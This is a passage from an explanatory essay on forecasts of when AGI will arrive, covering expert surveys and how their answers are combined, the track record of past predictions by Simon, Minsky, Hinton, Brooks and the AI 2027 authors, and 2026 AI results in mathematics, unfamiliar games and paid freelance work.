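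Adding Patel, who answers "never" to all three questions, delays the combined date by 30 years, to 2073, although Garcia and Lee have not changed their answers. With three people, the average reaches 50% only when Garcia's and Lee's probabilities add up to 150%. In the real survey, Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years and found that the exact figure made no difference.

Adamczewski points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls. Müller and Bostrom instead left out anyone who answered "never" and took the median of the remaining years, which gave 2040 for the 50% point. The mean of the same answers was 2081, because a few people chose very distant years and nobody could choose a year in the past to balance them. Dates from two surveys may therefore not be comparable if the organizers combined the answers differently.

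### Why similar questions give dates decades apart

In all three surveys, researchers asked when machines could do every job gave much later dates than those asked when machines could do every task. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The answers seem to conflict, because a job is roughly a collection of tasks. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too, so full automation should arrive with HLMI or soon after it. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was being inconsistent.

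Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they suggest several. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of those asked about jobs may have allowed for wars or other disasters. The people asked about jobs had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to go, most often suggesting one in computing or mathematics, close to their own work. Thinking about particular jobs may have made the difficulties of automating them more vivid. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

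The gap also looks larger than the disagreement behind it, because the probability of full automation rises so slowly. The average probability of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. The same rise for full automation takes from 2037 to 2116, or about half a point a year. At that rate, the date would move by about a decade if the average respondent became five points more confident. This may help explain why the full-automation date jumped by 48 years between 2022 and 2023.

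The choice of question could still affect what a government does. A policymaker might decide to spend money preparing for AGI only if it had more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. The HLMI forecast would justify the spending because it passes 10% in 2027, but the forecast for full automation would not, because it does not reach 10% until 2037.

The form of the question also affected the answers. AI Impacts gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. In 2023 the first group put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group put it 34 years away, in 2057. The second group may have given a later date because a question about the next 40 years makes a 40-year wait seem normal. Since nobody knows which form is more accurate, the team gives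 both equal weight.

Grace's team also tried a more indirect method. It asked respondents how far their own area had come toward human-level ability since they began working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same average rate. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another 20 years. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042.

A single survey in October 2023 produced dates of 2040, 2042, 2057 and 2116 for events that sound much the same. Grace and colleagues accept that effects this large are a reason to doubt the accuracy of any single answer. Changes between surveys are more reliable, because the wording stayed the same. In 2023, even the respondents who gave the later HLMI dates put it 34 years away, compared with 37 years for all respondents combined in 2022.

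### Whether long experience changes the forecast

Grace and colleagues divided a subset of their 2023 respondents into four groups by how long they had worked in the field, and again by how often they had been cited. Neither seniority nor citations had a statistically significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. Seniority also made little difference to how likely they thought an extremely bad outcome was.

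This is weak evidence about veterans. The groups had only 36 to 65 people each, so a difference of several years could easily have gone unnoticed. The median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI, so even the most experienced quarter probably included many people with 10 or 15 years of experience and few with 30. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll were closer to Hinton's generation, but only 29 of them replied, and the poll is more than a decade old.

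Where respondents had studied made a clearer difference. Those with a first degree from an Asian university expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Similar regional differences appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Nothing in the survey explains these differences, and they don't show that graduates of Asian universities are better forecasters.

No good evidence shows that long-time researchers as a group expect AGI much sooner or much later than their younger colleagues. That makes it harder to dismiss either the famous optimists or the famous skeptics as typical veterans. Whether a particular person's forecast is unusual depends on which survey question it is compared with. In May 2023, Hinton gave a range of 2028 to 2043. That autumn, the survey respondents who named years gave 2040, inside his range, while the answers of those who named probabilities implied 2057, well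 outside it.

Legg is much further from the average. He gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, while the combined forecast for HLMI by that year was only a little above 10%. Some of this difference arises because his minimal AGI has a lower bar, since it only has to match a typical person's thinking. But Müller and Bostrom also set their bar at a typical person's performance, and the most-cited authors in their survey gave 2050. Brooks, who gave a 50% chance by 2200, is as unusual in the other direction.

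### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. The survey covered method but not dates, so someone who expected a new approach to succeed by 2032 could agree with the 76%, as could someone who expected AGI in 2150. Tech Brew (2025) reported another survey, also without dates, in which 51% of AI researchers thought that research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favor fast development.

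The most recent large panel to forecast dates is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute questioned the panelists in April and May 2026 and published their answers in June. The experts on the panel include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders. The superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events, whether or not they know much about AI.

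The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. In each occupation, it would have to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Unlike HLMI, this definition does not require robots. It also allows a higher cost than HLMI does, but sets a high standard of skill.

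The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. The published median of 2050 applies only if it happens. On that condition, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

Without the condition, the forecast is later. An expert with exactly these median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% of 75%), which puts the unconditional 50% point at about 2057. That is the date to compare with Hassabis's 2030, because the institute's 2050 depends on the condition.

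Many of the same experts expect rapid progress in the near term. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. The experts apparently think that AI able to do a day's programming would still be far from able to do every office job, which is close to Brooks's objection to extrapolating from one kind of work. The near-term forecasts already looked cautious when the survey closed, because a new model had reached the range the panel expected for the end of the year.

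Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit a forecast, expect AGI much earlier. Grace and colleagues note that the site's median date fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Metaculus uses its own definition of AGI, and its forecasters are self-selected. Either could account for much of the difference from the institute's panel.

The way the Forecasting Research Institute frames its questions has also caused problems. Predicting when a panel will agree that AGI exists is different from predicting when it will exist, since people may argue for years over whether a system qualifies. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a similar question asking panelists to predict other people's judgements led to an error in an earlier report, which the institute revised after a reader explained the mistake.

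*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. Opinion may have shifted, but the questions are too different to measure by how much. Researchers might want to slow down because they think AGI is close or because today's systems are already doing damage, so these answers are weak evidence of when they expect AGI.

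### Who did not reply, and what the questions assumed

AI Impacts got survey replies from 17% of the researchers it contacted in 2022 and 15% in 2023. If researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to reply, the average forecast will be too early to represent the whole field. Suppose the 15% who replied gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but the other 85% would have given it 30%. The average for the whole field would then be 33%.

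Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey sent to so many people. To attract people without strong views, they offered each participant $50 and described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts and campaigners cannot have made up most of the sample.

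They also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Most of the characteristics they checked had no significant link to people's answers about HLMI, so the shortage of senior researchers is less of a concern. But people who replied may still hold different views from people with the same job and number of citations who did not.

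Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey and told them that even formulating such a questionnaire was "biased and is a waste of time". They then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two came from the most-cited group and gave earlier dates for human-level machines than that group's median, while the third came from the philosophy conference group and gave a later date than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but acknowledged that three answers were too few to be confident.

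Critics also object to the questions' assumptions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complains that many of the AI Impacts questions come from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some tell respondents to assume HLMI will be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it.

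Dietterich's point about assuming HLMI applies to the questions on whether its effects would be good or bad, but not to the timeline questions, where people could answer "never". Those answers pushed the combined date later. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. But she and her colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI rather than in forecasting, and recommend using the surveys alongside trends in the technology, economic models and the judgements of professional forecasters.

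## How accurate expert forecasts have been

Surveys and interviews record what researchers expect but don't measure how reliable those expectations are. Several famous forecasts from the 1960s to the 1980s predicted human-level AI too soon. Since 2024, forecasts of smaller steps, such as test scores and company revenue, have more often erred by underestimating progress.

### Early forecasts that came due

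The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, lists four from leading researchers of the time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person could do "within twenty years". He was writing about what would be technically possible and expected people to keep their jobs, but by 1985 no machine came close to having that ability.

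I. J. Good, who originated the idea of an intelligence explosion, wrote in the same year that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His forecast was less wrong than Simon's because he left a large chance that no one would. If he meant 60%, for example, that chance was 40%.

In a 1967 textbook, Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that within a generation, few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved." He gave no year, so the Archive counts a generation as 30 years and marks the forecast as failed in 1997.

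The Archive also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, writing in 1988, as confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. His book of that year, *Mind Children*, based its dates on hardware. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion calculations a second, and that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed by 2010. Supercomputers reached it in the early 2000s, but nobody knew how to program them to think like people. Kurzweil's forecast has the same weakness, because it also infers humanlike abilities from computing speed.

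Another remark on the list is less reliable as evidence of what Minsky believed, though it does show what journalists were printing about AI in 1970. That year *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, which the Archive does not mention. The quote also fits poorly with his textbook from three years earlier, in which he had allowed a whole generation.

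A list of failed forecasts doesn't show how often experts are wrong, because it leaves out the correct ones. In Donald Michie's 1972 survey, the most common answer was that human-level machines were more than 50 years away. The people who chose it were right, but they are less well known than Herbert Simon, whose forecast was wrong.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied the record more systematically in 2012. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, which two researchers had assembled by searching online. Only 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

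Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of forecasters predicted human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after they were writing. This was true in different decades, and the forecasts that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala could not tell the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, and concluded that expertise had added little.

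That last finding was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the public database had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column for the kind of argument behind each prediction instead, and they agreed this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, people who worked on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, as they did in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

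The cluster at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, but its meaning is uncertain. The database holds only predictions that people chose to publish and others repeated, and "in about 20 years" attracts more attention than "in about 200". It can also be reasonable to keep forecasting that AGI is 20 years away. Suppose AGI needs one discovery that has a 3.4% chance of happening each year. The chance of waiting more than 20 years is 0.966^20, or about 50%, so the median stays 20 years away until the discovery happens. The chance of going from 1965 to 2012 without it would be 0.966^47, or about 20%, so a wait that long would be somewhat unlikely but wouldn't prove that the forecasters were foolish.

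### Radiologists and mathematicians

In 2016 Hinton said that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The number of US radiologists grew 17% from 2014 to 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and the country still has a shortage of them.

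The headcount shows that Hinton's advice was bad, because a hospital that had followed it would now be short of doctors. But the headcount does not directly test his forecast, which was about how well software would read scans. Hinton's own correction, by a factor of two or three, would move the date from 2021 to between 2026 and 2031. He apparently also assumed that reading scans was most of the job. If software makes scans cheaper and doctors order more of them, hospitals may need more radiologists to handle the difficult cases and talk to patients.

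In mathematics, by contrast, researchers underestimated how quickly AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites the AI Impacts survey of late 2024, in which the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a major open problem until about 2054. The question's examples included the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. Todd reports that AI solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

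A forecast can be reasonable even if its median is far from the outcome. Someone with a median of 2054 may also have allowed a small chance of success by 2026. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had given a 7% chance by December 2027. Events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14, but Todd still calls his estimate "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the result, in July 2025. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

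AI Forecast Ledger also credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with correctly forecasting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the forecast came from a disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano in which neither man thought the medal likely. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. The result favors Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is useful evidence but less impressive than the label "correct forecast" suggests.

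### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has made his forecasts unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen by a certain year, that most would happen no earlier than a certain year, and that a few would not happen in his lifetime, which he defines as before 2050.

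In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", but that he had been a little too optimistic overall. In mid-2026 he settled seven more before their dates arrived, six in his favor. This left 19 open, none with a date before 2030, according to his *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

One of the seven predictions was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. Another prediction was that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. Brooks has not yet seen a robot do even one of these tasks reliably. His one wrong prediction was too optimistic. He had expected tourist flights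 to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026.

These results are good evidence that Brooks understands how slowly physical machines spread, but weaker evidence than a simple count of correct predictions suggests. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2029 or never, so a forecaster can score well by being too pessimistic. Brooks also grades his own predictions. When something seems to have happened earlier than he predicted, he may still count himself right if the product differs from what companies had promised. He does this with Waymo's taxis, for instance, because people can give the cars instructions remotely.

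His success in predicting language models is also debatable. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he now says language models were that thing, though he admits he had no idea what form it would take. But language models are themselves deep neural networks, so a stricter judge could say they did not go beyond deep learning.

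It is too early to judge Brooks's predictions closest to AGI, and his record on taxis and rockets does not establish whether they are right. He expects no AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and no robot in his lifetime that understands human existence as a six-year-old does.

### Which groups have done best since 2025

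In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd was among those who had predicted faster progress on both of the tests at the top of this table.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
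|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
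| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains on tests. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who expects another two points every six months will predict 8% a year later, but the score will reach 16% if it keeps doubling at the same rate.

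Forecasters did not always underestimate the pace of change. Most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and some forecasts were too optimistic. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was 81% by the end of 2025, below the median forecast of 88% in another survey. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the industry's revenue rate at the end of 2026 may also prove too high.

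Todd suggests assuming that whatever company leaders predict for six months' time will take between six and 18 months. A well-known forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei roughly fits this rule. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which AI Forecast Ledger counts as a miss, but at Anthropic itself the share had passed 80% by May 2026, 14 months later. The rule fits far less well with Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which the Ledger also counts as a miss. The Ledger deliberately chooses the loudest predictions, so its overall score of one hit in five is weak evidence about company leaders in general.

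Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, such as whether a government will fall within a year. Assuming that things will change less than the news suggests often makes forecasts on these questions more accurate. The same assumption leads forecasters to underestimate progress when a technology is improving exponentially. It might still make their AGI forecasts more accurate if the current trend ends before machines match general human ability.

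### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-author Eli Lifland has an outstanding forecasting record. Neither is a long-time AI researcher, but their scenario contains many numerical predictions with dates, which outsiders can check.

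When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, not the median, though many readers took the title as a forecast that AGI would arrive that year. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year, the most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time, and Lifland's was 2031.

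#### The authors' own grades

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the predictions in the AI 2027 scenario with events. They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes expected to take 13 months took about 20. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI 2027 also predicted that the score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

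The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by category first, but a simple mean would have given 75%. In July, after more data had come in, they raised their estimate to about 75%. In August their group, the AI Futures Project, put it at 70% to 90%. By then it had dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, so that change may explain part of the increase.

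The August review also lists failures that a percentage does not capture, because a scenario can be roughly right about the speed of the technology and wrong about what governments and companies do with it. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen. The leading company also secures its systems against criminal hackers and insiders, a standard that the group thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has met.

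#### How their forecasts moved

AI Futures Project's median dates for AGI first moved later and then earlier. The group defines AGI strictly, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its dates up to January 2026 come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
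| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later. Some overstated the change by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Part of the actual delay came from better modeling rather than from events. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the median for fully automated coding about three to five years later than the version behind AI 2027 did, mainly because the team had improved how it modeled AI speeding up AI research.

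Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they expected. By August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would fully automate coding at a leading company by November 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Lifland's median for the same milestone as January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take until after 2070.

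The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4%. All of them now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a leading company's human researchers, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

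The team deserves credit for publishing its old numbers and its mistakes. But Lifland's median for AGI was 2035 at the start of the year and may now be as early as 2027. A forecast that moves so far in ten months is a poor basis for planning around a particular year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the date should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the date. He also argues that many people who revised their forecasts in November were responding to evidence they should have used months before.

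### Huang's charge against Hinton

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of the chips that AI developers use, was asked about Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe. He answered "Enough predictions" and said that such talk was hurtful (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Huang said that he loved Hinton but that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and that a number was not scientific just because a scientist had said it.

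Huang's main example was radiology. According to a Chinese report of his remarks, he said Hinton had predicted that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years. Hinton's claim was weaker than that, although his advice to stop training radiologists is easy to read that way. Huang argued that reading scans is one task in a job whose purpose is to diagnose disease and care for patients. His argument explains well why the number of radiologists grew.

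One failed forecast does not make Hinton's others wrong. His ranges for the arrival of superintelligence run to the 2030s and 2040s, so it is too early to check them. He was right in his most important professional judgement, that neural networks would work, which he held when most of the field had given up on them.

Hinton answered in an interview with the Guardian in October. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he said he was trying to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, not making a prediction. He argued that people would not get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of overturning. He now puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next few decades at 10% to 20%. Constantin reports that Hinton also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

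This reply is only partly convincing. A probability is a kind of prediction, and Hinton cannot use the number to persuade people while declining to defend it. He accepts Huang's point that the number has no scientific basis, since nobody has experienced such a situation and everyone is relying on intuition. The same is true of Huang's view that the chance is zero. Hinton added that people's intuitions tend to agree with their financial interests.

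Hinton will also be hard to prove wrong. Someone who gave a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone by 2050 would still expect humanity to survive nine times out of ten. The only way to test such probabilities is to collect many forecasts from the same person and check whether the events they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. Hinton has made far too few dated forecasts for that.

### Why success on near milestones is weak evidence about AGI

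A forecaster who correctly predicted AI's test scores in 2026 has shown some understanding of the field and deserves more attention than one who was wrong. How much more depends on whether people who expect AGI at different times would have predicted different scores.

Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to be about five or about thirty years away, and AI then solves a famous mathematical problem. If the problem had a 60% chance of being solved with AGI near and a 30% chance with AGI far off, the probability that AGI is near rises from 50% to 67%. But LeCun, who thinks AGI needs new discoveries, makes an exception for mathematics. Someone who shares his view might have given the result a 55% chance even with AGI far off, and the probability that AGI is near would then rise only to 52%. The result is strong evidence against the forecasts of researchers who expected the mathematics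 to take until 2054, but much weaker evidence against LeCun's date for AGI.

Errors also grow as forecasts extend further into the future. If progress runs at 75% of the expected pace, a milestone expected in two years arrives eight months late, which may look like a success, while one expected in twenty years arrives almost seven years late. This assumes a constant pace, but the forecasters disagree most about whether progress will speed up or stall.

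AGI forecasters also can't learn from repeated results, as weather forecasters do every day, because AGI will arrive at most once. A dozen correct forecasts of AI benchmark scores are less helpful than they seem, because a single cause, such as better training for reasoning, may have raised all the scores together.

The AI Futures Project's latest forecast will be a better test than most because it covers almost the whole range of office work and can be checked soon. Suppose the project gives a 50% chance that such AI will exist before 2028, while a more cautious expert gives 3%. If it arrives in time, the result will favor the project by about 17 to 1. If it does not, the result will favor the cautious expert by only about 2 to 1, because the project considered both outcomes equally likely.

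## What recent AI results say about the competing forecasts

AI results from 2026 rule out some of the skeptics' claims about which abilities AI lacks. AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures and worked out the rules of games without having them explained. Other claims concern physical work or learning a job over many months, where AI has achieved much less.

### New ideas in mathematics

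Open problems in mathematics are a good test of the common complaint that language models only recombine what people have already written, because no solution exists for a model to copy. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a function called the zeta function equals zero. Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6% of the zeros fit the hypothesis, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026).

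Levent Alpöge, who had guided Claude for months, then released the full proof on 20 November. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that the proof also covers a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI's results came earlier in the autumn, starting in September, when its internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. It was the first AI to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Mathematicians argued over how much of the work was human, and OpenAI denied rumors about the proof's origins. In October the company released hundreds more solutions, including a proof of the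 Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, and her opinion is better evidence of a new idea than the problem's fame.

People cannot yet learn much from the Riemann proof. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in it within a day, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to 60,000 pages. A mathematician would need 16 years to read it at ten pages a day, though Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof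 has to give people insight, so the AI proofs fall short. That is a serious complaint about the proofs' value to mathematics but a weaker reason to doubt the AI's ability, since Claude helped to prove a hypothesis that had been open since 1859.

Yates compares the proof to Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later admired it. The comparison also shows that one success is little evidence of ability in other fields, since AlphaGo found moves that no person would have played but could only play Go. Claude has a far wider range, but in mathematics, as in Go, a computer can check whether the machine has succeeded. LeCun had already made an exception for mathematics, so the proofs do not affect his main argument.

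### Unfamiliar problems

Marcus and Mitchell have both argued that AI does badly on problems unlike its training data. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built its test ARC-AGI-3 to measure this. The test puts an AI system in a simple turn-based game without instructions, and the system has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve every game. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%.

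| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | No score given |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reported the November figure of 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*, and Mowshowitz reported the other November figures.

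The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the surrounding software for the higher score. But a person playing a new game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, though the standard setup is fairer for comparing different companies' models. The 37-point difference in September shows how much a model's performance can depend on its memory, which is close to the weakness Sutton emphasizes.

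GPT-6 Astra was efficient as well as accurate. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize had tested. Efficiency matters here because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. However, the comparison covers only the number of actions, not the cost of computing, which was about $19,000 for the best run.

Astra built a small world model of each game by writing down the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the pieces, which it then used to plan. The shorthand left out most of what was on the screen and kept what mattered for the next move. LeCun wants a representation to do much the same, but Astra did it with symbols.

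In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily" vindicating, since he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He was impressed but rejected Greg Brockman's claim that Astra was AGI. He said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He complained that outsiders did not know how the system works, which matters for the forecasts. If Astra's skill came from more training of the usual kind, it counts against the view that AI needs new discoveries. If OpenAI added a new component, the skeptics were right that something was missing, and the company found it quickly.

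LeCun repeated his criticism of language models in Seoul the month after Astra's release. Astra's games do not test his claim about physical laws, because a few symbols can describe the whole state of a game, but nobody can write down everything that matters about a physical setting such as a kitchen. Mitchell's concern is also partly unresolved. A harder test would be to disguise a game that Astra has already solved and check whether it recognizes the same rules.

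### Paid freelance work

Freelance projects are closer to ordinary jobs than puzzles are. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid people to do. Judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed on 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed on about 21%.

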